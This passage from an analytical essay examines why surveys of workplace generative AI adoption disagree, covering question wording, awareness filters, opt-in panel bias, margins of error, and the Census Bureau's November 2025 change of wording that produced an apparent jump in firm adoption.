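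Of all workers, 6% used AI daily for at least an hour a day (65.7% of the 9.1% who were daily users), and about 2% used it for four hours or more. If the same proportions held for the 12% who were daily users in November 2025, the shares would have been about 8% and just under 3%.

These proportions come from perhaps 300 daily users among the 1,000 workplace users in the November 2024 round, so the margin of error on the 22.9% is around 5 points even before weighting. But the result was similar when the RPS economists placed some of their questions in the December 2024 Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey that uses a different panel provider. There, 73% of daily users spent an hour or more a day with AI.

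The answer options seem to have affected responses here too. In August 2024, when the top option was "60 minutes or more", 43% of daily users chose it. In November, the options went up to four hours or more, and 66% chose one of the two above an hour. Some of the increase may have come from lighter users leaving the daily group, but the longer list may also have made an hour sound less extreme. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the August times out of its series because the categories aren't comparable.

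The same paper finds no growth from November 2024 to May 2026 in the average weekly hours that workplace users spend with generative AI. The FRED Blog describes existing users as relying on AI more heavily and reports that the share of all work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. But that is a share of everyone's hours, so it goes up when more people start using AI, even if existing users spend no more time with it.

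By a rough calculation, nearly all of the growth in hours came from new users. According to Bick and colleagues, the share of workers who use generative AI rose from 31.0% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 46%. The share of hours spent using it rose by 54%, so hours per user rose by only about 5%, which is small enough to look flat on a chart. Users were also only slightly more likely to have used AI in the past week, at 87% compared with 85% in late 2024.

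Dividing the share of hours by the share of users also gives an estimate of time per person. In the second quarter of 2026, 6.3% of hours spread over 45.2% of workers comes to about 14% of the average user's working time, or between five and six hours in a 40-hour week. The median user in the Hartley survey reported five hours. An average and a median can differ, particularly when a few people use AI all day, but these two figures are similar. Executives in the SBU reported less use. Allen notes that 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

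To measure time saved rather than time spent using AI, the RPS asks people who used generative AI for work in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They answer in bands, the highest of which is more than four hours, and workers who didn't use it that week count as having saved nothing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the savings at 1.4% of all work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024, 2.0% a year later and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

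A saving of 2.0% of a 40-hour week averages 48 minutes across all workers, or about two and a quarter hours each if divided among only the 35.2% who had used AI in the week before the November 2025 survey. Both figures rest on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, which is harder to judge than whether they used AI on a given day.

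## What the question tells workers to count as AI use

Two workers who use the same software with the same frequency can give different answers if their surveys define AI use differently. Gallup asks about AI "in your role" and defines AI broadly, as a computer doing or enhancing a human task. The RPS asks only about generative AI "for your job" and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples.

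Pew has worded its question in two ways. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025), conducted September 2–8, 2025, asked workers "how much of your work is done with AI", and 21% said at least some of it was. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), conducted February 17–23, 2026, first asked adults whether they ever used an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". It then asked employed chatbot users whether they used one "for tasks at work". These questions produced Pew's latest workplace figure, 38% of workers.

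The table compares these questions with Gallup's and the RPS's at the two dates when Pew asked. Pew's September figure includes every worker who said any of their work was done with AI, including those who answered "not much".

| What the survey counts | August or September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: employees who use AI in their role at least a few times a year | 45% | 50% |
| Pew: workers with any of their work done with AI | 48% | – |
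| RPS: workers who use generative AI for their job | 37% | 43% |
| Pew: workers who use AI chatbots for tasks at work | – | 38% |

### A broad term or a narrow one

A broader term should produce a higher rate, because everyone who uses a chatbot uses generative AI, and everyone who uses generative AI uses AI. The February 2026 figures follow this pattern, at 50% for AI, 43% for generative AI and 38% for chatbots. But some of the gap between Gallup and the RPS arises because Gallup's total also includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

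Pew's two surveys make a better comparison because they drew on the same panel. The rate fell 10 points from September to February, even though both Gallup and the RPS found that AI use at work grew over that period. Sampling error on the difference is about 3 points, so most of the drop must come from the wording. But the questions differ in more than the term, since one asks about work "done with" AI and the other asks about using a chatbot.

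The February survey also asked the same people a broad and a narrow question. Of all adults, 51% said they interacted with AI at least once a day, but only 24% used a chatbot that often. "Interact" is broader than "use" and probably includes people who come across AI without choosing to.

A broad term captures more uses only if respondents understand it broadly. When Pew Research Center asked adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models. Search engines were named by 3%, and driverless cars by less than half a percent. Many people who read "AI" in a Gallup survey are presumably thinking of something close to the RPS definition, so I expect the broader term to add a few points to Gallup's total, but not to double it.

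Surveys that use the same term can also report quite different rates. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports that 27% to 29% of workers used generative AI in their "professional role" in June 2025, depending on the size of their employer. Bick and colleagues found 35% in the RPS a month earlier. A cashier or a warehouse worker may think "professional role" doesn't cover her job, a problem the RPS avoids by asking about "your job." But the Brookings figures come from only about 860 workers on a different kind of panel, so wording may explain only a small part of the gap.

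NORC's *AI Adoption Report* uses the question "How often do you use AI at your workplace?" Taken literally, "at your workplace" means a location, so the question leaves out an accountant who uses AI while working from home and includes a receptionist who asks ChatGPT for a recipe over lunch. The wordings "for your job" and "in your role" avoid both problems.

### Product names as memory aids

Bick and colleagues named products in the RPS because they thought some respondents would know the products better than the concept. A shift supervisor who has never heard the phrase "generative AI" may still remember using ChatGPT to write a notice, so naming products should raise the count. But it could also lower the count among people whose tools look nothing like the examples. Someone who reads the names of two chatbots and an image generator may not think of the button that shortens a draft in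 an email program.

A proper test would ask two random groups the same question but name chatbots to only one of them. The nearest substitute is a comparison between Gallup and Pew. Kemp reported that a little over six in ten of Gallup's AI users used chatbots in mid-2025. If that share was the same in February 2026, about 31% of employees used chatbots, compared with the 38% Pew found after naming three of them. Pew's figure is higher, as expected if naming chatbots increases reported use, but the 31% estimate may be too low because chatbots may have become more common among AI users since mid-2025.

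The RPS also asks which products people use. In late 2024, 32% of adults aged 18 to 64 used ChatGPT, 19% used Gemini and 16% used generative AI embedded in existing software, such as Microsoft Copilot. But only people who have already said they use generative AI see this list, so someone who uses only the Copilot panel in her word processor might answer no to the first question and never see the option that describes her.

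### AI built into other software

Workers can report only the AI they notice. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound because respondents may not think of features such as automatic writing suggestions as generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab makes the same point about spell checking and autocomplete.

Gallup's definition should capture more of this use, but workers still have to recognize it. Gallup's Harter says in HR Brew's *New data reveals AI use has doubled in the last two years* (2025) that production workers may have a lot of AI "behind the scenes" of their work without seeing it as something they use themselves.

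People often use AI without realizing it. Brookings cites a late-2024 study by Gallup and Telescope in which about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI features each week, but only 36% realized that these products used AI. The products included navigation apps and virtual assistants, so the study provides little direct evidence about offices. But a delivery driver who follows a navigation app all day arguably uses AI in her role by Gallup's definition, and she may well answer "never". In the fall of 2025, 49% of employees gave that answer, a share that would probably be lower if everyone applied the definition literally.

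Search engines create a similar problem for the narrower term. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% used chatbots. At least 11% of adults therefore read AI summaries without using a chatbot. A search query is arguably a prompt and the summary is generated text, so a paralegal who reads these summaries at work fits the RPS definition. Her answer depends on whether she thinks of searching as using generative AI.

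Workers don't always notice when they are using AI, which lowers the rate in all of these surveys. Measured against each survey's own definition of AI use, the shortfall is probably larger for Gallup than for the RPS. Neither rate is a strict lower bound on true use, though, because it could still be too high if the survey's panel contains too many AI enthusiasts.

A survey that counted every embedded AI feature would also be less useful in some ways. Nearly all office workers would count as users because of their spam filters, and the rate would barely change when they started using chatbots.

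### Using AI and having work done with it

Someone who asks a chatbot to fix one email a month uses AI for her job, but she might reasonably say that none of her work is done with AI. Pew's September question should therefore produce a lower rate than a question about use. Its answers, for workers with one job or a main job, show that this depends on where the line is drawn:

| How much of their work is done with AI | October 2024 | September 2025 |
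|---|---|---|
| All or most | 2% | 2% |
| Some | 14% | 19% |
| Not much | 24% | 27% |
| None | 40% | 38% |
| Not sure | 3% | 3% |
| Had heard nothing about AI in the workplace, so not asked | 17% | 12% |

The share of workers who do at least some of their work with AI is 21%, less than half of Gallup's 45% for total use a few weeks earlier. Adding those who answered "not much" raises it to 48%, slightly more than Gallup's total. "Not much" probably covers both light users and people who mean "practically none", so the 21% is a better measure of work that noticeably involves AI, and the 48% is closer to a measure of any use.

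The phrase "done with AI" could also raise the count. In its introduction, Pew tells workers that both employers and workers can use AI. An insurance clerk whose company uses AI to sort claims before they reach her might say that some of her work is done with AI, even though she never uses it herself.

Since August 2025, the RPS has measured AI use both for the job as a whole and for individual tasks. It shows workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, asks which they perform, and then asks which of those generative AI regularly helps with. Bick and colleagues find that about 15% of occupations have adoption rates above 70%, but no single task does. For example, 81% of computer programmers use generative AI for their job, while the highest rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. The rate for a whole job will usually be higher than the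 rates for its tasks, because a worker counts as a user if AI helps with any part of her job, and the average worker performs 4.7 of the ten tasks.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults about ten tasks, asking whether they used AI for each one and how much of the task AI performed. Among workers who did each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for record-keeping to 57%. Twenty percent of workers said AI now handled at least one task they had previously handed to a coworker or contractor.

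### Asking first whether people have heard of it

Pew's September survey asked its question about work only of people who had heard of AI in the workplace. The RPS used a similar filter until August 2025. It defined generative AI, then asked whether respondents had heard of it. Those who said no skipped the rest of the AI questions and were counted as non-users.

In August 2025, the economists who run the RPS tested the filter by randomly assigning respondents to two groups. The first group got the old sequence, a question about awareness and then one about use. The second group went straight to the question about use. Those who said they didn't use generative AI then chose a reason, and one option was that they hadn't heard of it.

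In the first group, 79.6% had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. Bick and colleagues found similar rates of use in both groups among people who had heard of it, so overall use was higher in the second group. The pattern held for use at work and at home, and for people with and without jobs.

This is much stronger evidence than any comparison between surveys, because respondents were assigned at random. Both groups saw the same definition in the same month, and only the order of the questions differed. If use among people who had heard of generative AI was identical in the two groups, the second order would raise the adoption rate by 11% (88.4 divided by 79.6), from 40% to about 44%, for example.

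Bick and colleagues suggest that some respondents said they hadn't heard of generative AI because they guessed this answer would lead to fewer questions. The incentive is plausible because panel members receive $1.65 to $2.75 for each completed survey (30% to 50% of the $5.50 that the RPS pays), however many questions they answer. In the second group, answering no to the first question immediately led to another, so the shortcut was less obvious.

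Someone who regularly uses ChatGPT but has never heard it called "generative AI" could also honestly answer that she hadn't heard of the concept before the survey. The old sequence would then have counted her as a non-user.

Under the old sequence, reported awareness in the RPS was 79.4% in August 2024 and 79.6% a year later, although actual awareness should have grown. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had heard nothing about AI chatbots fell from 28% in August 2024 to 13% in February 2026. The flat rate in the RPS favors the economists' explanation that many of the people saying no were trying to finish sooner.

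### Two sets of figures for 2024

Bick and colleagues corrected the 2024 figures by giving more weight to respondents who used generative AI, which raised reported use by about 5 to 6 points. The adjustment matched rates of use at work and at home across groups defined by gender, age, education and employment. It didn't include how often people used AI, but a version that included this gave very similar results.

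The paper kept its title, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, through every revision, so two sets of figures now circulate under the same name:

| Version and period | Any use, adults 18–64 | Use for work | Used for work last week | Used every workday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft: August 2024 | 39.4% | 28.0% | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| Published: August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | 28.2% | 12.1% |
| February 2025 draft: August and November 2024 | 39.6% | 26.5% | 22.9% | 9.0% |
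| Published: August and November 2024 | 45% | About 32% | 27% | 10% |

The "about 32%" is an average of the published rates for the two months, weighted by sample size.

The estimate of use for work in August 2024 was 19% higher in the published version than in the first draft, but the difference in awareness alone would have raised it by only 11%. The rest of the increase may have come from somewhat different rates of use between the two groups among people who had heard of generative AI, or from other changes to the weights.

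The correction also assumes that the filter hid as many users in 2024 as it did in 2025. Bick and colleagues base this on the flat awareness rate, but the rate could also have stayed flat if fewer people really had heard of generative AI in 2024. In that case, more of that year's "no" answers were honest, and the revised 2024 rates are somewhat too high. The revised figures are still better than the drafts, which didn't correct for a bias that the experiment clearly showed.

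Mixing the two sets greatly exaggerates growth. The RPS rate for use at work was 37.4% in August 2025. That is more than 9 points above the first draft's figure of 28.0% for a year earlier, but only about 4 points above the published figure of 33.3%.

The higher figures appeared in Bick and colleagues' revision of October 27, 2025, and sources based on earlier versions still give the lower ones. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, a summary of the first draft, reports 39.4% for overall use and 28% for use at work. Brookings quotes 39.6% from the February 2025 draft.

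Pew has since removed a similar filter from its chatbot question. In August 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and 33% of all adults had. In February 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use one, and 49% said yes. Dropping the filter may explain some of that 16-point rise, although the newer wording excludes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

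## Who is sampled, and whether the surveys agree on growth

Two surveys with identical questions would still get different rates if they reached different workers. Gallup recruits respondents by random sampling. The RPS and the survey by Hartley and colleagues rely on people who signed up to take surveys online. These people may use AI more than other workers do, which would make those surveys' adoption rates too high. If the mix of people also changes from one wave to the next, the results can show growth or decline that never happened.

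| | Gallup | RPS | Hartley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of respondents | Gallup Panel, recruited at random | Qualtrics panel, recruited online | Dynata panel |
| Workers covered | Employees of organizations, 18 and over | Employed adults, 18 to 64 | Workers 18 and over, including the self-employed |
| Size per wave | 22,000 to 24,000 employees | About 5,000 adults, of whom about 3,500 are employed | About 4,200 |
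| Weighted on | Gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, region | All of these plus marital status, children, income, employment and occupation | Sex, age, education, race |

### Random invitations and volunteers

Gallup recruits panel members by dialing random landline and cellphone numbers or contacting randomly chosen addresses. The workforce survey runs on the web, and only about 80,000 of the panel's roughly 100,000 members can be reached by email, so about a fifth can't take it. Those members presumably use AI less than the rest, so even Gallup's sample probably leans a little toward people who are comfortable online. Many of the excluded members may be retired, which would limit the effect on a survey of employees.

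Companies build opt-in panels from online advertisements or customer lists, such as the members of an airline loyalty program, and most let people join without an invitation. Gallup points out that nobody then knows how likely any given person was to be included. Gallup has a financial interest in this argument because it sells access to its own random panel, but the argument is correct.

The 15 million members of the Qualtrics panel signed up online. Hartley and colleagues describe their method as simple random sampling, with a "probabilistic draw" from Dynata, another survey company. But a random draw from a list of volunteers can't correct for who joined the list.

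A little algebra shows how much this could matter. If AI users are r times as likely as non-users to be in the sample, and the true adoption rate is p, the survey will find

measured rate = r × p / (r × p + 1 − p)

If 35% of workers use AI and users are 1.25 times as likely as non-users to take part (r = 1.25), the survey finds 40%. If the true rate then rises to 40%, the survey finds 45%. Both results are 5 points too high, but the growth is almost exactly right. An opt-in panel can therefore measure growth in AI use well even when it misstates the level, provided r stays the same. If r rises from 1 to 1.25 between two waves, the survey reports a 5-point rise even if AI use hasn't changed.

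### What weighting can fix

Qualtrics invites people to take the RPS so that the sample roughly matches the population on gender, age, race, education, marital status, children, household income and region. It drops anyone who finishes in less than half the median time or won't promise to give their best answers. Bick and colleagues report that Qualtrics staff then remove around 10% of responses as suspicious.

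A procedure called raking corrects the remaining imbalances. Every respondent starts with a weight of one. Raking adjusts the weights until men and women have the correct shares, then adjusts them for age. The age adjustment slightly changes the gender shares, so raking repeats the cycle until all the categories match their targets at once. The RPS uses 295 categories, many of which combine characteristics, such as women with an associate degree. The targets come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly household survey, and include the employment rate and the share of workers in each broad occupation.

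The visible imbalances in the RPS sample were small even before weighting. In late 2024, 45.3% of its employed respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42.0% in the CPS. Graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use generative AI for work (roughly 40% against 20%), so without weighting, the extra graduates would have raised the adoption rate by only about 0.7 points. The unweighted sample also had too many managers, who use AI more than most workers, and the occupation weights correct that too.

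Neither Gallup nor Hartley and colleagues weight by occupation. Hartley and colleagues weight only by sex, two education groups, four age groups and four racial groups, so if one of their waves happened to include too many programmers, the weights would correct little of the excess.

None of these weighting schemes can correct for differences the surveys don't measure. Two bookkeepers of the same age, education and income get the same weight, even if one joined an online panel because she likes trying new software and the other has no interest in it.

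### Does the RPS reach too many AI users?

Bick and colleagues raise this worry themselves. Their first reply is that the RPS matches official statistics it was not designed to match. Its distribution of weekly earnings is close to the one in the CPS. The correlation between industry shares in the two surveys is 0.91 after weighting, where 1 would be a perfect match. They add that earlier work found close agreement on hours worked, job tenure and working from home.

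These checks make a badly skewed sample less likely. The one on working from home is probably the most relevant, since people who work at home tend to spend their days at a computer. But a panel could match the country on every check and still overrepresent workers who are keener on AI than their colleagues. The check on college majors gives some evidence of such a skew. Among respondents with college degrees, computing, mathematics and statistics was the field most overrepresented relative to government data, and weighting improved the overall match on majors only slightly.

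The reply also compares AI use directly with a February 2024 Pew survey, which drew people from a list of postal addresses and included those without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29% who reported using it in the RPS in August and November 2024.

This match is hard to interpret because the RPS readings came six to nine months later, while ChatGPT was spreading quickly, and because the later correction for question order raised the RPS figure to 32%. A later Pew survey, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses in its adoption tracker, found that 34% of all adults had used ChatGPT by late February 2025. Linear interpolation between the two Pew figures gives about 31% for the fall of 2024. The figure for people under 65 was probably higher, because the 34% includes older adults, who use ChatGPT less. So the corrected RPS figure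 looks about right, and this comparison gives no sign that the RPS sampled far too many AI users. However, Pew counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, which is a slightly looser criterion.

Bick and colleagues also cite an April 2024 YouGov survey in which 18% of US adults used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 19% in the RPS. This is weaker support because YouGov also uses an online panel of volunteers.

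### The replication in a second survey

In December 2024 the RPS economists added their AI questions to the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), which the company IncQuery fields to adults aged 20 to 64. The raw SWAA sample matched the population less closely than the RPS sample did. For example, 59% of its respondents were women. The SWAA's own weights also implied that only 59% of people in this age group had jobs, compared with 76% in the CPS. Bick and colleagues therefore replaced them with weights built with the RPS method.

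| Share using generative AI | RPS, August and November 2024 | SWAA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For work | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| Outside work | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Either | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| For work, every day last week | 9.0% | 6.6% |

These figures come from the February 2025 draft, before the correction for question order, so both columns are lower than they would be now.

The rates for work differ by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error of about 1.8 points for two simple random samples of this size (6,951 and 3,516 workers). The daily rates differ by 2.4 points, which is too much for sampling error. Most of that gap comes from the RPS's August wave, which offered a shorter list of answers. In November alone, the RPS daily rate works out at 7.6%, and the remaining 1-point difference could easily be chance.

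The replication shows that the RPS result doesn't depend on one company's panel, which matters because panels differ in how they recruit and pay people. But the members of both panels volunteered to take surveys online. If such volunteers use AI more than other people, the two surveys could agree and both be too high. Only a comparison with a random sample can detect that, so the Pew check is more valuable than the SWAA one even though the match is less exact.

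### Did Gallup and the RPS disagree in the fall of 2025?

Between August and November 2025, Gallup's total rose from 45% to 46%, while the RPS rate rose from 37.4% to 40.7%. Kemp described Gallup's change as flat and wrote that overall adoption appeared to be slowing. Allen noted that RPS growth had been strongest in the most recent quarter. A reader of both would reasonably conclude that one of the surveys was wrong.

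Whether they conflict depends on the sampling error of each change. The RPS had 13,920 employed respondents over the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, or about 3,480 per wave. The same calculation as for the change in Gallup's daily rate, but without a design effect, gives

1.96 × √(0.374 × 0.626 / 3,480 + 0.407 × 0.593 / 3,480) ≈ 2.3 points

Gallup's samples are more than six times as large, so the same formula gives a margin of 0.9 points. The two changes differ by 2.4 points (3.4 minus 1.0), with a margin of √(2.3² + 0.9²), or about 2.5 points, so the surveys don't clearly conflict. Accounting for the precision lost to weighting would widen that margin.

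Weighting widens all of these margins. Gallup's design effects for the two surveys were 2.46 and 2.26. Bick and colleagues don't report design effects for the RPS, so the second row below is based on the assumption that they were the same as Gallup's.

| Assumption | Gallup: +1.0 | RPS: +3.4 | Difference: 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random samples | ±0.9 | ±2.3 | ±2.5 |
| Gallup's design effects in both surveys | ±1.4 | ±3.5 | ±3.8 |
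| The same, with the August RPS rate based on half the sample | ±1.4 | ±4.3 | ±4.6 |

The last row accounts for the question-order experiment in the August 2025 wave. Bick and colleagues reweighted the group that got the old questions so that its rates of use matched those of the group that got the new ones. If the published August rate includes that adjustment, it effectively depends on the second group alone, and the row assumes that group was half the sample.

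Gallup also rounds its published figures to whole numbers, so its total could have risen by anywhere from 0 to 2 points, and the difference between the surveys could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 points. The surveys would conflict only if the difference were at the top of that range and the margins were the unrealistic ones in the first row.

The RPS increase is also uncertain, because it is larger than the margin in the first row but about equal to the one in the second. The RPS's design effect could be smaller than Gallup's, because its quotas leave less for the weights to correct, or larger, because it weights on many more characteristics. If the design effect was below about 2.2, and the full August sample counts, the increase was more than sampling error.

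This is a weak test, however, because the margins of error are around 4 points, so two surveys could differ by 3 points in true quarterly growth without the difference being detectable.

The two surveys may also differ without contradicting each other, because Gallup's total includes people who use AI only a few times a year. When one of them starts using it every week, the total doesn't change, but their answer to the RPS may well switch from no to yes. Makridis finds that this shift was common in Gallup's panel. By mid-2025, about one in three occasional users were becoming frequent users from one survey to the next, and growth in late 2025 came mostly from people using AI more often. Gallup's frequent use rose by 3 points between August and November, almost exactly as much as the RPS rate did. Both surveys may therefore have recorded the same change, even though it doesn't appear in Gallup's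 total.

### The longer record

Sampling error matters less over longer periods, because real growth accumulates and the margin doesn't. Bick and colleagues publish the RPS rate for every quarter since the survey first covered generative AI in full:

| Survey month | Workers using generative AI for their job | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | – |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | −2.3 |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | +1.7 |
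| May 2025 | 35.1% | +2.3 |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | +2.3 |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | +3.4 |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | +2.7 |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | +1.8 |

The RPS rate rose by 7.8 points from August 2025 to May 2026, and Gallup's total rose by 7 points between the same two quarters. Over the full year from the second quarter of 2025, the RPS rate grew by 29% and Gallup's total by 30%. The two surveys use different panels, definitions and thresholds, so their levels differ, but they show nearly the same growth.

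The RPS rate's 3.4-point rise in November 2025 was the largest so far, as Allen says, but it doesn't show that adoption was speeding up. It was only 1 point above the average quarterly rise of 2.4 points since November 2024, and every reading in that period is within about three-quarters of a point of a straight line.

Gallup's flat quarter looks similar. Its total went from 40% to 45%, 46% and 50% in successive quarters. If growth was really steady at about 3 points a quarter, the August reading of 45% was 1 to 2 points too high, which would make the rise before it look too big and the next one too small. The margin of error on a single Gallup reading is about 1 point, so chance could explain much of this, but perhaps not all.

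The only drop in work use in the RPS series, from August to November 2024, is also about the size of the survey's sampling error. Overall use, at work or elsewhere, rose from 44.6% to 46.3% between the same two waves, so a real decline at work seems unlikely.

Gallup's August 2026 reading of 53% was only 1 point above the previous quarter's. After the fall of 2025, that isn't enough to conclude that growth has plateaued.

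### The survey that fell

Hartley and colleagues, by contrast, found that use at work rose and then fell. An earlier version of their paper, quoted in the blog post *Survey evidence on the labour market impacts of generative AI* (2025), reported a rise from 30.1% in December 2024 to 43.2% in March and April 2025 and 45.9% in June and July. Use was down to 37% by September, and the current version of the paper puts it in the mid-to-high 30% range at the end of the year.

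Futurism called the drop a major one "month to month", although the readings came from separate quarterly waves. *A Questionable A.I. Plateau* quotes a news article that treated the drop as a sign of stagnation, alongside the RPS finding that daily use had barely moved in a year, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025. That pairing was misleading because the RPS's overall rate for work rose by 4 points over the same year, and the shorter answer list in August 2024 had probably inflated that month's daily rate.

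Sampling error can't explain the survey's 9-point drop. With about 4,200 respondents per wave, the margin of error on a change between waves is about 2 points for simple random samples and about 3 with a design effect like Gallup's. The survey's estimate also rose by 13 points in another interval. If the drop were real, about one in five workplace users would have stopped using AI at work over a single summer, when both Gallup and the RPS found more people using AI.

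In a footnote, Hartley and colleagues say the late-2025 decline is consistent with plateauing interest in generative AI tools, and point to falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". But search volume is weak evidence about workplace use. People search for a product's name mostly when they are looking for it. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has a bookmark or an app, and many employees use AI inside other software. Search volume also includes students and others who aren't at work. The falling searches also don't explain the 13-point jump a few months earlier.

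A change in who answered is a more plausible explanation. Given a true rate, the formula for a sample with too many AI users also gives the amount of overrepresentation needed to produce the measured rate. The table uses the RPS rate, interpolated to the month of each wave, as the true rate.

| Wave | Hartley and colleagues | RPS, interpolated | How likely users were to be sampled, relative to non-users |
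|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 30.1% | 31.6% | 0.9 times |
| March–April 2025 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 1.5 times |
| June–July 2025 | 45.9% | 36.2% | 1.5 times |
| September 2025 | 37% | 38.5% | 0.9 times |

The first and last of these waves agree with the RPS, and the middle two are too high by the same factor. Workers taking up AI in the spring and dropping it in the fall would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. A difference in how those two waves were recruited, screened or weighted seems more likely, though the paper doesn't describe one.

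The coarse weights alone are probably not the cause. They group workers with graduate degrees, nearly 50% of whom used generative AI in December 2024, with workers who have only a bachelor's, 37% of whom did. But even if the graduate-degree share of that group had risen by 25 percentage points, the overall rate would have risen by less than 2 points.

Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly. Supervisors of construction and extraction workers had the highest adoption rate of any occupation group, at 74%, ahead of computer occupations at 68%, though that could be chance in a small group. *Survey evidence on the labour market impacts of generative AI* calls the answers about time savings "very fishy", because nearly every task supposedly took between 25 and 39 minutes with AI, and repair work showed one of the biggest gains. Careless answers don't explain the rise and fall, but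 they make it harder to trust an unusual result from this survey over two others that agree.

The revised series may no longer include the peak. In the July 2026 version of the paper, adoption reached approximately 30% by the end of the first quarter of 2025, whereas the earlier version had 43.2% for March and April. The new version describes a rise and then a plateau in the mid-to-high 30s, although it keeps the footnote about a decline. The 30% may loosely refer to the December wave, but the sample totals also fit badly with the old series. Over all six waves, about 30% of respondents used generative AI at work. If the waves were about equal in size, the earlier rates through the end of 2025 would put the average at almost 32% even if nobody in the final wave, in March 2026, had used AI. Either the earlier weights raised the rates a great deal, or the economists have since revised the series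 downward.

In November 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still listed this survey as the exception, with adoption falling while Gallup and the RPS showed it rising. The Lab's source was the January 2026 version of the paper.

The survey's adoption rate at the end of 2025 is much easier to reconcile with the RPS than its change over time. Hartley and colleagues still ask first whether people have heard of generative AI, and end the survey for those who say no. In the RPS experiment, the same filter reduced reported awareness, which lowered measured adoption by about a tenth. Correcting for that would raise the survey's rate from 35%–39% to about 39%–43%, a range that includes the RPS rate of 40.7% in November 2025.

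## How the Census Bureau's question changed the share of firms

The share of firms reporting AI use in the BTOS jumped from about 10% to about 17% in November 2025 because the Census Bureau had changed a few words of its AI question. The peak in the survey by Hartley and colleagues has no known cause.

### The question and its old wording

The core question covers the previous two weeks, and businesses can answer "yes", "no" or "do not know". Only "yes" counts toward the adoption rate. The Census Bureau tells businesses to include all their US locations, subsidiaries and divisions, so a chain with 40 shops should answer "yes" if one of them used AI.

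Until October 2026 the question listed four examples of AI: machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. A footnote in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) defines AI as systems and software that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Neither the examples nor the definition names a product, so a florist who writes captions with ChatGPT has to work out for herself that this counts as AI. The RPS mentions ChatGPT by name.

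The sample excludes farms and is split into six panels. Each panel gets the survey once every 12 weeks for a year, so consecutive readings come from different firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% for the rounds between November 2025 and February 2026.

The Census Bureau first asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 3.7% of firms had done so in September 2023, and about 10% had two years later. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". It kept the two-week period and the four examples.

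Allen explains that the Census Bureau had worded the question narrowly because it wanted to capture significant uses of AI. The Bureau contrasts producing goods or services with simple tasks such as drafting emails.

But interviews with businesses showed that the question wasn't working as intended, according to Bureau findings quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no, but later mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or said that their ordinary software included AI tools.

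Only some of these answers were mistakes. A consultancy that writes client reports with AI but answers no because it "doesn't produce anything" has misread the question, and such errors make the old rate too low even by its own definition. A bakery that uses AI only to screen job applicants is correct to answer no.

Among five large industries, Allen finds that the new wording raised the share of firms reporting AI use proportionally least in professional services, by 47% (10.6 points), and most in manufacturing, by 159% (7.5 points). The manufacturing figures imply that about 5% of manufacturers reported using AI under the old wording and 12% under the new one. Manufacturers almost certainly knew that they produce goods, so most of their increase probably came from AI used in the office rather than from confusion over the old wording. In professional services, a contract or an analysis for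 a client is the product, so the old question already covered more of the AI use.

### Why the jump isn't growth

In the year to September 2025, the rate under the old question rose by 3.9 points, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace it would have gained less than a point by mid-November, but the measured rate rose by about 7 points, to 17.3%. It then stayed between 17.2% and 17.8% until the end of December. A real surge in AI use would be unlikely to start and stop in the few weeks when the Bureau was changing its form.

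A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a boom in late 2025 that didn't happen. Rescaling the old figures to meet the new ones doesn't solve the problem, because it requires knowing how many firms used AI outside production in earlier years. Multiplying the old figures by 1.73, the ratio of 17.3% to 10%, puts adoption in September 2023 at 6.4%. Adding the 7.3-point difference instead puts it at 11.0%. Adoption then grew 2.7-fold by November 2025 under the first method, but 1.6-fold under the second.

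Properly linking the two series would require asking comparable firms both questions in the same weeks, but the published data don't overlap. Poleg's *Firms using AI* sensibly charts them as separate series with a visible break.

The Bureau's new question was better, but switching to it meant starting again and losing track of how adoption had grown since 2023. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, spoke to a Census economist who had opposed the change for that reason.

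### The new series, and a second change of wording

The Bureau has now used three wordings:

| The question asks about | Collection began | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
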